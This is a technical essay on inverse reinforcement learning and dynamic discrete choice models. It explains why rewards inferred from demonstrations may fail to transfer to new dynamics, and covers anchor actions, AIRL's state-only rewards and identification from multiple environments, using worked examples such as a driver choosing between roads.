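The expression in the first brackets is potential shaping under the new dynamics, so on its own it would lead to the same behaviour as the true reward r. The last term is spurious. In it, p − λ is how much less likely each next state has become, h(s′) is the credit attached to that state, and β discounts that credit by one step. The reward for an action is too high if the action used to lead to states with a high h and no longer does.

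In the example, let d be the amount by which h is higher on the open road than in the jam, and let β be 0.9. The roadworks move 0.4 of the probability from the open road to the jam, so the learned reward for the motorway exceeds the driver's actual reward by 0.9 × 0.4 × d = 0.36d. If d is 5, the error is 1.8. The learned reward for the back road is correct, because nothing about that road has changed. The error is also zero when the change only moves probability between places with the same h.

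The same credit would do no harm if the machine gave it on arrival, based on the place actually reached. The credit and the later deduction would then match under any dynamics, as Skalse and Abate prove. The problem comes from fixing the credit in advance as part of the action's reward, averaged over the old odds. The demonstrations fit both versions equally well. The self-driving car in Rawat and Rust's example has the same problem when it leaves the city.

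Changing the discount factor from β to β′ also leaves a residual term, (β − β′) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′). Planning with a different discount factor therefore requires knowing the demonstrator's own, but that isn't sufficient.

### Cloning as a choice of reward

Since h can be any function of the state, it can be the demonstrator's own value function V. The reward then becomes

r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = log π(a|s)

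So the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses it as a stand-in for the true reward because computing it requires only the choices. In the driver's case, this reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for the motorway and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the back road.

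Suppose a soft-optimal planner uses this reward, log π(a|s), in another environment. If every future state has a value of zero, the value at the junction is log(exp(−0.22) + exp(−1.61)) = log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0. The same holds in every state, because the action probabilities sum to one. Zero everywhere therefore solves the soft Bellman equation, and it is the only solution. The dynamics and the discount factor have no effect because they only multiply zeros. The planner takes each action with probability exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s).

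Soft-optimal planning with the reward log π thus returns the cloned policy in every environment with the same states and actions. Cloning amounts to choosing, from the set of rewards that fit, the one with h = V. This reward explains every choice by the immediate reward for the action. A driver with this reward likes motorways but has no preference about where they lead, because every location has a value of exactly zero.

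Some methods for learning a reward make this selection even though they were not designed to. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from the machine's, and the machine uses the classifier's score as its reward. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely and the dynamics are deterministic, the score equals log π, which is no more than a clone already contains. Learning a transferable reward requires further restrictions on the reward's form.

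The reward log π is still useful in the source environment. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it gives the right difference in value between any two policies there, because shaping shifts both values by the same amount. Someone could use it to calculate how much the driver would gain by always taking the motorway, without knowing why the driver likes it. The paper adds that the result generally fails under other dynamics or another discount factor.

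A planner that maximises log π with no entropy bonus behaves differently from the clone. In the source environment, it finds the best policy for the true reward. In a new environment, it heads for places where the demonstrator's choices were predictable, because log π is closest to zero there. On a long street with no turnings, for example, log π would be zero at every step.

Setting h = V in the spurious term gives the condition for cloning to transfer. The term becomes

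β Σₛ′ V(s′) [ p(s′|s,a) − λ(s′|s,a) ]

which is the expected future value that the change takes away from action a. If it is zero for every action in every state, the clone is exactly right in the target environment, however different the dynamics look. A diversion that brings the driver out on another street, just as close to home, is harmless in this sense. The clone is also right if every action in every state loses the same amount. If the roadworks made both roads out of this one junction equally worse, the clone would still choose correctly at the junction but might go wrong earlier, where the driver could have avoided coming this way at all.

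How often the driver should take the motorway depends on how much worse a jam is than the open road. If a jam is 5 units worse, the log-odds of taking the motorway fall from 1.39 to −0.41, so the driver should take it 40 per cent of the time, but the clone still predicts 80 per cent. If a jam is only 0.1 units worse, the correct figure is 79 per cent.

The demonstrations don't determine V, because each reward that fits them has its own value function, V − h. Demonstrations from the source environment alone therefore cannot establish whether a policy cloned from them will transfer. Establishing this requires outside knowledge of how good the states are for the demonstrator.

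### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred from demonstrations in one environment is not guaranteed to transfer to an environment with different dynamics. If the dynamics differ in even one state, some rewards that fit the demonstrations have different optimal policies in the new environment than the true reward does. They also measure how differently two rewards rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. However small the change in dynamics, the largest distance between rewards that fit the demonstrations is 1 in the new environment. The theorems cover soft-optimal demonstrators, perfectly optimal ones, and any others whose behaviour depends on an action's average reward but not on how that reward varies with the outcome.

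One example is a square grid whose edges wrap around. In the source environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for any of these moves. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left, they produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every move is straight, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

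The example for the discount factor has three states, and the agent can go from the first to the third directly or through the second. Adding γX to the reward for entering the second state, where γ is the demonstrator's discount factor, and subtracting X from the reward for leaving it does not change the demonstrator's behaviour. But if γ = 0.9 and X = 100, a planner with a discount factor of 0.95 values the entry bonus at 90 and the exit penalty at 95, so the route through the second state is worth 5 units less to it than before. The error grows without limit as X increases. Errors of this kind are possible in every environment except those in which actions never affect what happens next.

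These theorems rest on three assumptions. First, the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, which the slippery floor example relies on. Second, the reward is otherwise unrestricted. Third, a guarantee must hold for every reward that fits the demonstrations, however strange.

I find the last assumption the most important in practice. Suppose the roadworks are minor and raise the chance of a jam from 10 per cent to 12. The spurious term for the motorway is then 0.9 × 0.02 × d, or 0.018d. It would reverse which road is better only if d exceeded 77. A difference of 1.39 units is enough to produce the driver's 80 per cent preference, so a jam would have to matter about 55 times as much as that difference. Most analysts would rule out such a driver, though one is possible under the theorem.

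When the reward depends only on the state and action, the spurious term is at most the product of β, the share of probability that moves, and the gap between the highest and lowest values of h. Assuming a limit on that gap therefore limits the error at each step, although the errors can add up over a long trip. Skalse and Abate sketch a related solution for cases where the true reward is likely to be simple and the learning method looks for simple rewards, but they leave specific results for later work. The theorems show that a good fit in one environment doesn't guarantee a good fit in another, but they don't show that a sensibly chosen reward will usually fail.

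### Questions with the same answer under every fitting reward

Economists have asked which forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the data, rather than whether the data determine a single reward. In their terms, a counterfactual is a question about conditions that differ from those in the data. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a test of whether the answer depends on which of these rewards one picks, and the test covers nearly every counterfactual in applied work.

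The formula for r_h explains most of their results. If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same and the new conditions only add known amounts to the reward, the h terms are still potential shaping, and they still cancel. The commuter's bridge is an example. With σ = 2 minutes, the 73 per cent share means that log π is one unit higher for the bridge than for the tunnel. Six extra minutes subtract three units, which leaves −2 and a forecast of 12 per cent. This matches the earlier forecast, even though the reward used here is log π, which under new dynamics would only have returned the clone.

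The analyst has to know the added amount in units of reward. Six minutes are worth three units only if two minutes are worth one unit, and that rate came from the earlier calculation, under the assumption that the commuter cared only about minutes.

Removing an action is also safe, as long as the remaining actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities as before. Van der Laan and colleagues consider removing an option from a treatment menu. A clinic that has recorded its doctors' choices could use log π as the reward to forecast what they would prescribe without one of the drugs and how much value they would lose by their own standards. The clinic needs to assume nothing about the doctors' true reward except that their choices are soft-optimal for it. Removing an action may not be safe if it also removes states, because the probability of reaching those states has to be reassigned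 to other states.

Behavior is harder to predict when a new action is added. The prediction requires the new action's reward to equal a known amount plus a weighted average of the existing actions' rewards, with weights that add up to one, and its dynamics to be the same weighted average of the existing actions' dynamics. A second bridge identical to the first meets both conditions, but a ferry probably doesn't.

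Forecasts usually fail when a reward changes by a percentage. Cutting one action's reward by a tenth also cuts the h terms inside it by a tenth, so they no longer cancel. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show this with a model of firms entering and leaving a market. The data cannot separately determine a firm's entry cost, its fixed running cost and its scrap value (what it recovers on closing), so researchers commonly set one of them to zero. The model fits the observed choices perfectly whether they set the running cost or the scrap value to zero, but either can distort its forecast for a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs. If they set the running cost to zero, estimated profits are too high, and so are the entry costs and scrap values that match the firms' behaviour. The subsidy is then too large, and the model exaggerates how often firms will enter and leave to take advantage of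 it. If they set the scrap value to zero, estimated entry costs are too low or even negative, and the forecast can go in the wrong direction.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues' study of American farmland has one counterfactual of each kind. It starts from Paul Scott's 2013 model, in which landowners decide whether to plant crops and pay a cost for switching. Scott set some switching costs to zero because earlier research gave little guidance. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added resale prices, reasoning that the price of a field measures V, the value of owning it in its present condition. These prices gave them information that the landowners' choices could not, and they used it to reject Scott's zeros. Both versions of the model gave the same forecast of how land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But their forecasts differed, some in opposite directions, for a rise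 in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertilizer tax.

For new dynamics there is an exact condition. Collect the rewards of action a in all states into a list r_a, write F_a for the table of probabilities with which a leads from each state to each other state, and pick one action J for reference. All the fitting rewards obey

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and b_a follows from the choice probabilities and the dynamics. Once the analyst fixes the rewards of J, the rewards of all other actions follow from the data. All rewards that fit the data give the same forecast under new dynamics only if the change leaves A_a the same for every action a. The analyst can check this from the two sets of dynamics without estimating a reward. This condition holds if actions have no effect on the next state in either environment, but such a problem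 doesn't need planning. In most other problems it fails unless the reward has a restricted form.

Predicting how a change will affect people's welfare is harder than predicting how they will behave, because two reward functions that both fit the data can predict the same behaviour after the change but imply different effects on welfare. If the change adds known amounts to the reward, however, the data determine both the behaviour and the effect on welfare.

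### A check before relying on the answer

Most practical cases fall between the safe questions and the worst case. The direct way to locate a given case is to solve the target environment under several rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well and see whether the answer changes.

The reward log π makes this easy to set up. Choose a guess W(s) for how good each state is to the demonstrator, and compute

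r_W(s,a) = log π(a|s) + W(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) W(s′)

Every such reward fits the demonstrations exactly, and its soft value in the source environment is W. Setting W = 0 gives the clone. Other guesses can come from any evidence of how good the states are, such as travel times, resale prices or the demonstrator's own account. The procedure requires a clone, the discount factor, and a model of the dynamics in both environments.

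The only feature of W that matters for the driver is how much better the open road is than the jam. The table gives the forecast share of trips by motorway under four guesses and three changes.

| Open road better than jam by | A toll worth 1 unit on the motorway | Chance of a jam rises from 10% to 12% | Chance of a jam rises from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the clone's assumption) | 60% | 80% | 80% |
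| 2 | 60% | 79% | 66% |
| 5 | 60% | 79% | 40% |
| 10 | 60% | 77% | 10% |

The toll adds a known amount, so the guess has no effect. (The 60 per cent in the first row comes from replanning with the toll included. A clone that isn't updated would stay at 80 per cent.) The minor roadworks alter the dynamics, and the theorems apply to them, but the forecast barely changes over any plausible range. The demonstrations leave the forecast for the major roadworks almost entirely undetermined.

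The guesses have to differ in ways that matter for the change at hand. If three value functions all treat jams as a minor nuisance, their agreement doesn't show that their shared prediction is right. Training the same reward network from several random starting points is a weak substitute because the runs may all end up in the same part of the set of value functions that fit the demonstrations. It is more thorough to search the whole set for the highest and lowest answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive bounds of this kind for quantities such as average welfare, and mild restrictions on the model can then narrow them step by step.

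A machine that only has to pick the better road for this driver during the major roadworks needs an estimate of whether the gap is more or less than 3.85 units, where the log-odds cross zero. It doesn't need an exact share. Asking the driver which road they would take during the roadworks might be enough to determine which side of 3.85 the gap is on.

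## Restricting the form of the reward

An analyst who cannot ask the driver anything can still arrive at a single reward by assuming more about it. The demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined, so the analyst has to add equivalent restrictions. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state, an assumption the demonstrations can never contradict. Machine-learning researchers have often assumed instead that the reward depends only on the state, which the demonstrations can contradict.

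### An action whose reward the analyst knows

Suppose that every state has one action, J, whose reward the analyst knows. Economists call it an anchor action. With σ = 1, the softmax rule gives V(s) = Q(s,J) − log π(J|s), and writing out Q(s,J) turns this into

V(s) = r(s,J) − log π(J|s) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,J) V(s′)

The demonstrations supply π, the analyst supplies r(s,J), and only the values V are unknown. There is one linear equation for each state, and because β is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. Every other reward then follows from

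r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

This is the same formula that turned a guess W(s) about the value of each state into a reward that fits, but the anchor lets us calculate W(s) instead of guessing it. Rawat and Rust credit the calculation to a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, and Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 identification results use the same kind of assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, that some known way of mixing the actions has an average reward of zero in every state.

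The calculation is easiest when the anchor action ends the problem. Take someone reading a novel that comes out in episodes, who can either read the next one or give up the series for good. If giving up has a reward of zero and nothing follows it, its long-run value is zero, and the first equation shrinks to

V(s) = −log π(leave|s)

The share of readers who leave therefore shows how much the rest of the series is worth to them. Suppose 10 per cent leave before episode 5 and 25 per cent leave before episode 6. Arriving at episode 5 is then worth 2.30, and arriving at episode 6 is worth 1.39. The long-run value of reading episode 5 is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With β = 0.9, arriving at episode 6 accounts for 0.9 × 1.39 = 1.25 of that, so the reward for episode 5 itself is 0.95.

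The demonstrator also has to take the anchor action often enough for the analyst to measure its probability. If 1,000 readers reach an episode and a quarter of them leave, the standard error of V is about 0.05. If only 1 per cent leave, it is about 0.3, because the estimate depends on just ten people.

### When the anchor is wrong

An error in the anchor is a problem only when it differs between states, since an error that is the same in every state just adds a constant to all the rewards.

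The driver from the previous section, who takes the motorway 80 per cent of the time, shows how bad this can be. At the junction, the analyst can use the back road as the anchor. On the open road and in the jam, the driver has only one available action, so that action is the anchor. An analyst who knows nothing about the driver's feelings may set all three rewards to zero. A jam is then worth as much as the open road, and the reward for the motorway is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This reward reproduces the recorded choices perfectly. For the major roadworks, though, the structural estimate gives the same 80 per cent forecast as the clone, which is the reduced form. The right answer is 40 per cent if a jam is 5 units worse than the open road.

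The analyst could not detect the mistake with any amount of data from the same roads. Once the anchor is fixed, there are exactly as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities, so some set of rewards always fits, whatever value the analyst gave the anchor. The same problem arises in an applied study with Kalouptsidi and colleagues' firms, whose running costs or scrap values researchers had set to zero for convenience.

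An exit can also be the wrong anchor, though it looks safer than a back road. Suppose episode 5 ends on a cliffhanger, and readers who quit there lose 1 unit because they keep wondering what happened. The value of being about to read episode 6 is then 0.39 instead of 1.39, and the reward for episode 5 is 1.85 instead of 0.95. An analyst who assumed that quitting had zero reward would think readers put up with a mediocre episode to get to the next one, when they actually enjoyed it.

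### Readers who can stop

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used this exit anchor in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* to model 15 months of reading and payment records from a serialized fiction platform, where readers could pay for the next episode, wait for free access or leave. The state included the chapter text, which they fed to neural networks, and the model allowed for different types of reader. Two types, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

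Lee and colleagues used the estimated rewards to try out pricing schemes and found that free access can increase a reader's later purchases. Rawat and Rust explain that free access helps readers who are willing to pay get through the weaker episodes, so the platform earns more by charging for the engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free. That advice depends on the model distinguishing weak episodes from strong ones, which it does less reliably when the exit value is wrong.

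Rawat and Rust also report that the model was tested against a field experiment. It was estimated on the control group, whose conditions had not changed, and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin had tested a structural model this way in 2006. This is the right kind of test because the forecast comes from one set of conditions and the outcome from another. But Rawat and Rust give no figures for the error, and Lee and colleagues don't mention the experiment in their abstract.

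How much such a test supports the anchor also depends on what the experiment changed. A new price, once converted into units of reward, only adds a known amount to the reward for reading, so even a model with a badly wrong exit value would pass. A change in waiting times alters the dynamics, so a good forecast of its effects would be evidence for the anchor.

*Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, by Lee, Vineet Kumar and K. Sudhir, studies a natural experiment on a US fiction platform that shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts across 10,000 series, with over a million users. Shorter waits substantially increased reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, while drastic ones could reduce paid reading, though less so where episodes ended on strong cliffhangers. One could test whether a structural model estimated only on the old waiting times predicts these effects. The cliffhanger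 result also suggests that an anchor of zero at every episode is worth checking.

In software for the method, the anchor is also part of the model. The *Serialized-Content Example* in the documentation of econirl, a package for estimating such models, simulates readers who read, wait or leave, and fixes the values of leaving and of the state that follows it.

### A reward that depends only on the state

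Engineers training a robot rarely know the reward for any action. They may be more willing to assume that the demonstrator cares about where the robot is and not how it got there. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built their adversarial method, AIRL, on this assumption in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

It grew out of generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had published a year earlier. GAIL also trains the machine against a classifier, called the discriminator. Once the machine behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best discriminator gives every move a probability of one half, so it contains no information about what the demonstrator wants.

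AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form. For a move from s to s′ by action a, the probability that it came from the demonstrator is

D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / [exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s)]

where π is the machine's current policy and

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the candidate reward, and the two terms in h are potential shaping. Training repeats three steps: the machine acts under its current policy, the discriminator adjusts g and h to separate the machine's moves from the demonstrator's, and the machine improves its policy using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. That reward equals f − log π, so the machine maximises f plus an entropy bonus, as a soft-optimal demonstrator would.

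If training succeeds completely, D is one half everywhere, and f is the clone's reward again, the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. What matters is how f splits into g and h. If the true reward r depends only on the state and each action has one certain outcome, then log π(a|s) = r(s) + βV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and writing c(s) for h(s) − V(s) gives

βc(s′) = c(s) + r(s) − g(s)

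The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so c must have the same value in every state that the demonstrator could reach from s in one step. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and they also count states as linked if a chain of such links connects them. Their decomposability condition requires every state to be linked to every other. When it holds, c is the same everywhere, so g differs from r only by a constant. The shaping term h then matches V up to a constant, and g can be used in a new environment without h.

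The condition fails, for example, if a commuter is always at work at noon and at home at midnight. No state leads to both a noon and a midnight, so c can take different values at the two times. The learned reward may then overrate being at work and underrate being at home, but this won't affect behaviour until someone can stay at work overnight.

Chance outcomes cause a different failure. A traveller at a station can stay there, take a train to B, or buy a mystery trip that ends in A or C with equal probability. The next day the traveller is back at the station. Adding 1 to the reward for A and subtracting 1 from the reward for C changes no choice, since the mystery trip is worth the same on average. Both the original and altered rewards depend only on the state, and all the states are linked because the station can lead to any of them, itself included. But the two rewards can lead to different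 choices once the traveller knows that every mystery trip will go to A. Fu and colleagues list deterministic outcomes as a condition for the result about g and h, but not for their more general theorem on state-only rewards. The mystery trip shows that the general theorem also needs this condition or a substitute.

Enough variety in the actions can take its place. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on randomly generated environments with 16 states, four actions and chance outcomes, where only one state carried a reward. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward, and planning with it was optimal under new dynamics. Any leftover shaping would need the same average under all four actions in each of the 16 states, which gives 48 equations for 16 unknowns. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the shaped version, which did little better than acting at random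 under the new dynamics.

### The shifted maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues ran two larger tests of transfer in simulation. They trained the demonstrators on a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used to score the results.

In the first experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go round on the left in the demonstrations, and in the test the only way was round on the right. The policy that GAIL copied from the demonstrations scored −29.9, where higher is better. An older adversarial method, which evaluates whole trips instead of single moves, scored −41.8 with a state-only reward. AIRL with a state-only reward was the only method that reached the goal consistently. When AIRL's reward could depend on actions, the point headed along the old path into the wall.

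The second test changed the agent's body instead of its surroundings. The demonstrator was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. In the target environment, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked. Trained with AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The transferred GAIL policy didn't move forward and scored −58.8. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so training on the learned reward closed about half the gap between the GAIL policy and that score.

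The maze comparison between the two versions of AIRL is more informative than the comparison with GAIL, because both versions could practise in the new maze and differed only in what the reward could depend on. The GAIL policy had no such practice, and its inputs didn't indicate that the legs were gone. Its failure is expected of a clone and doesn't show that a learned reward is the easiest remedy.

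### What later work found

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) ran AIRL on the disabled ant with the original simulation code but could not match the published result, so they reprinted the original score of 130.3 in their table. They also gave GAIL's score on the ant as −29.9, which is actually its score in the maze. They then rebuilt AIRL around a newer training algorithm and tested it on four standard walking and running tasks with no change of dynamics. After heavy tuning, it reached 19 per cent of the demonstrator's score on one task and about zero on the other three.

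Restricting the reward to states has held up better than the method. Ni and colleagues' own algorithm also learns a state-only reward, but it adjusts the reward until the machine visits the same states as often as the demonstrator. It scored 141.1 on the disabled ant, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a state-only reward scored 145.5. Three different algorithms have now produced a reward that got the damaged ant moving, though one of those results is hard to reproduce.

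Ni and colleagues see a weakness in the adversarial approach itself. The discriminator only has to correct the machine's current policy, so the final reward may be a poor guide for a machine that starts from scratch. This matters for transfer because the machine has to learn a new policy in the target environment. Fu and colleagues had also noticed the problem, and kept samples from the previous 20 rounds of training to limit it.

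Ni and colleagues also tested a cloned policy, but only on the undamaged robots. On their ordinary ant, it earned 22 per cent of the demonstrator's score with four recorded runs and 47 per cent with 16. The best version of their own reward-learning method earned more than 80 per cent in both cases, but it had the advantage of practice in the simulator, which behavioural cloning doesn't use. Neither study gave a clone demonstrations from the damaged ant, so neither tested whether a few new recordings could replace the learned reward.

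In the latest defence of AIRL, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute poor transfer to the training algorithm. They replace decomposability with the requirement that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy and I is the identity matrix. They prove that a randomly drawn P almost always meets this requirement when there are many states, and conclude that AIRL's design is sound.

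The mystery trip is a counterexample to their claim that the condition is sufficient. The traveller can get from any place to any other by way of the station, which gives P − I the required rank, but the rewards for A and C are still undetermined. Ruling out leftover shaping depends on the differences between the traveller's actions, and P averages over those actions.

Zhang and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only the current policy's experience, because reusing old experience makes the recovered reward less stable. In the target environment, where the reward is fixed, reusing old experience saves time. They report much better transfer from combining the two. The instability may explain part of Ni and colleagues' trouble, since the algorithm they built into AIRL reuses old experience.

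### Actions with costs of their own

All of this assumes that the demonstrator cares only about states. Rawat and Rust consider that rare in economics, where people's choices usually reduce their reward directly, through a toll, the price of an episode, or the effort of changing jobs.

Unlike an anchor, the assumption can be checked. A state-only reward has one value per state, while a policy with four actions to choose from has three independent ones, so most policies fit no such reward. Under a state-only reward, the log-odds between two actions are

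log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β Σₛ′ [p(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,b)] V(s′)

Under a state-only reward, the demonstrator must choose two actions equally often if they lead to the same places with the same probabilities. A toll bridge and a free bridge that take the same time and end at the same junction would each get half the traffic. If 90 per cent of drivers take the free bridge, no state-only reward can explain it.

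If restricting the reward causes trouble in a simulated robot, the robot imitates badly even when nothing has changed. Fu and colleagues report an example from a running task with a two-legged "half-cheetah", where AIRL scored 1,839.8 when the reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not. On the undamaged ant, the score fell less, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3. They do not explain the difference. A demonstrator that was saving effort as well as running would produce it, but so would a network that was harder to train.

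When the costs of actions are measurable, the analyst can keep most of the benefit. Suppose the reward is g(s) − w·c(s,a), where c is a known cost such as a toll and w is its weight. Adding w·c(s,a) to log π(a|s) gives an expression with the same structure as before, so the analyst can recover g by the same argument. The spare equations will usually determine w as well. The analyst must then assume that nothing else about the actions affects the reward, which is much easier to believe for a toll road than that drivers don't mind tolls.

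Lee and colleagues kept AIRL's discriminator but let g depend on the action. They then set g to zero for leaving and h to zero in the state that follows leaving. These two values determine h at every episode, and h in turn determines the reward for reading. This adds the economists' anchor to a machine-learning method, but it also brings back the anchor's weakness, which is that we can no longer detect a mistaken assumption from the fit.

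Some applications need neither restriction. Zhao and Liang applied AIRL to taxi routes in Shanghai, and Rawat and Rust attribute the study's success partly to its modest aim of matching the routes drivers took, on a road network where the outcome of each turn is certain.

Redefining the state to record the last action as well as the location keeps the reward state-only, but replaces the ambiguity about the reward with a gap in the data. A liking for the left road becomes part of the reward for being in the state "in town A, having come by the left road". At the fork where left always led to A, the demonstrations would then determine how much better this state is than "in town B, having come by the right road". After the roads swap, however, a traveller who goes left arrives in the state "in town B, having come by the left road", which never occurs in the records. Only trips on which the left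 road led to B would fill this gap.

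## Observing the demonstrator in several environments

Trips on which the left road leads to B would have to come from a second environment. At the fork, a second value of p was enough to separate a liking for the road from a liking for the town. The same idea works in much larger problems and lets the analyst drop the assumptions about the form of the reward, but it requires the demonstrator to have the same reward in both environments and to know how each one works.

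### Why a second environment helps

The driver uses the motorway on 80 per cent of trips when the chance of a jam is 10 per cent. The analyst cannot tell from those trips alone how much better the open road is than a jam, a gap of d units. Suppose there are also records from the major roadworks, when the chance of a jam was 50 per cent and the driver used the motorway on 40 per cent of trips. The log-odds of using the motorway fell by 1.8, from 1.39 to −0.41. The roadworks lower the motorway's long-run value by 0.9 × 0.4 × d, or 0.36d. Setting this equal to 1.8 gives d = 5, and the analyst can then forecast the driver's choices for any other chance of a jam.

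The general argument is about which changes to the reward could go unnoticed in both environments. A change goes unnoticed in the first environment if it is potential shaping with some function h, and in the second if it is potential shaping with some function k. To go unnoticed in both, it has to be both at once:

β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s) = β Σₛ′ λ(s′|s,a) k(s′) − k(s), for every state s and action a

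Here p and λ are the two sets of dynamics. There is one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state. If the actions' effects vary enough, h and k must be constant, which only adds the same number to every reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two such environments determine the reward up to that constant, which does not change any plan. A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can replace the second environment, but it is hard to see how an analyst would know that two people differ only in their discount factors.

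This remedy has an advantage over an anchor action, because the data can contradict its assumptions. With 1,000 states and four actions, there are 4,000 unknown rewards. One environment supplies 3,000 independent choice probabilities, and two supply 6,000. For most pairs of policies, no single reward function then explains both. If an analyst finds no such function, the demonstrator's reward changed between environments, the demonstrator misjudged the dynamics, or the softmax rule is wrong.

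### Checking a pair of environments in advance

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a calculation. Write P_a and Λ_a for the tables of probabilities with which action a leads from each state to each other state in the two environments. Put I − βP_a and I − βΛ_a side by side, and stack these pairs for all the actions. The result has a row for each state and action and two columns for each state. Its rank is the number of columns that remain after removing any that the others can reproduce. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

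rank = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The one missing column corresponds to the constant. The check needs only the dynamics, so an analyst can run it before asking anyone for a demonstration. One pair that passed was a grid of 100 cells in which a random move replaced the intended one with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other.

Some parts of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments the demonstrator is observed in. A driver may hate rain, but no choice of road changes the weather, so the driver's choices never reveal this dislike. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never fully determined when some part of the state, like the weather, evolves entirely on its own. A machine that cannot change the weather either doesn't need the hidden part to choose well, but an economist who wants to know how well off drivers are does.

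Often the analyst wants to predict the policy in one particular environment and does not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues give a test for this case. Adding a third environment adds |S| unknowns, the values of its states. If its rows raise the rank of the matrix by exactly |S|, demonstrations there would determine those values but add no information about the reward. Every reward that fits the first two environments then gives the right policy in the third. If the rank rises by more, at least one fitting reward gives a wrong policy. Kalouptsidi and colleagues asked a similar question about forecasts from a single environment.

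In a model of a firm, two source environments failed the first test but passed the second. The firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of that choice, and the two environments differ only in the size of the productivity shocks, which have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. With 400 states, determining the reward requires a rank of 799, and the actual rank was 552. The second test succeeded for a third environment whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the two source environments determined it exactly.

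That forecast assumes perfect knowledge of the firm's policy. With real records, a forecast at 0.6 would have to be based on the small difference between 0.02 and 0.04.

### Environments that are too alike

In the driver example, the minor roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 10 to 12 per cent, which is enough in principle to pass the rank test. But they lower the log-odds of choosing the motorway by only 0.018d, so the analyst must divide the observed change by 0.018 to recover d. With 1,000 trips before the roadworks and 1,000 during them, the standard error of the estimate is about 6 when the true gap is 5. The same number of trips during the major roadworks gives a standard error of 0.3. Matching that precision with the minor roadworks would take more than 400 times as many trips.

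*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which this problem reverses the recovered reward. The demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for each step spent in the good one of two states. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in the bad state slightly raises the chance of staying there, and the other actions still have no effect. If the increase is 0.01 and β is 0.9, a soft-optimal demonstrator in the bad state takes that action 49.8 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite reward takes it 50.2 per cent of the time. The rank condition holds, but the difference between these shares reaches twice the standard error only after about 50,000 visits to the bad state.

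An analyst who settles on the opposite reward will do badly wherever actions affect the next state. Suppose one action in the good state now leaves it and the other stays, while every action in the bad state leads to the good one. With σ = 1, the demonstrator would leave the good state on 34 per cent of visits, and a machine with the reversed reward would leave on 64 per cent.

Errors in the estimated dynamics also make the rank test unreliable, since even small random ones can make dependent columns look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix to pass the test by a margin that grows with the error. Cao and colleagues had already noted that accuracy depends on how close the equations come to having extra solutions.

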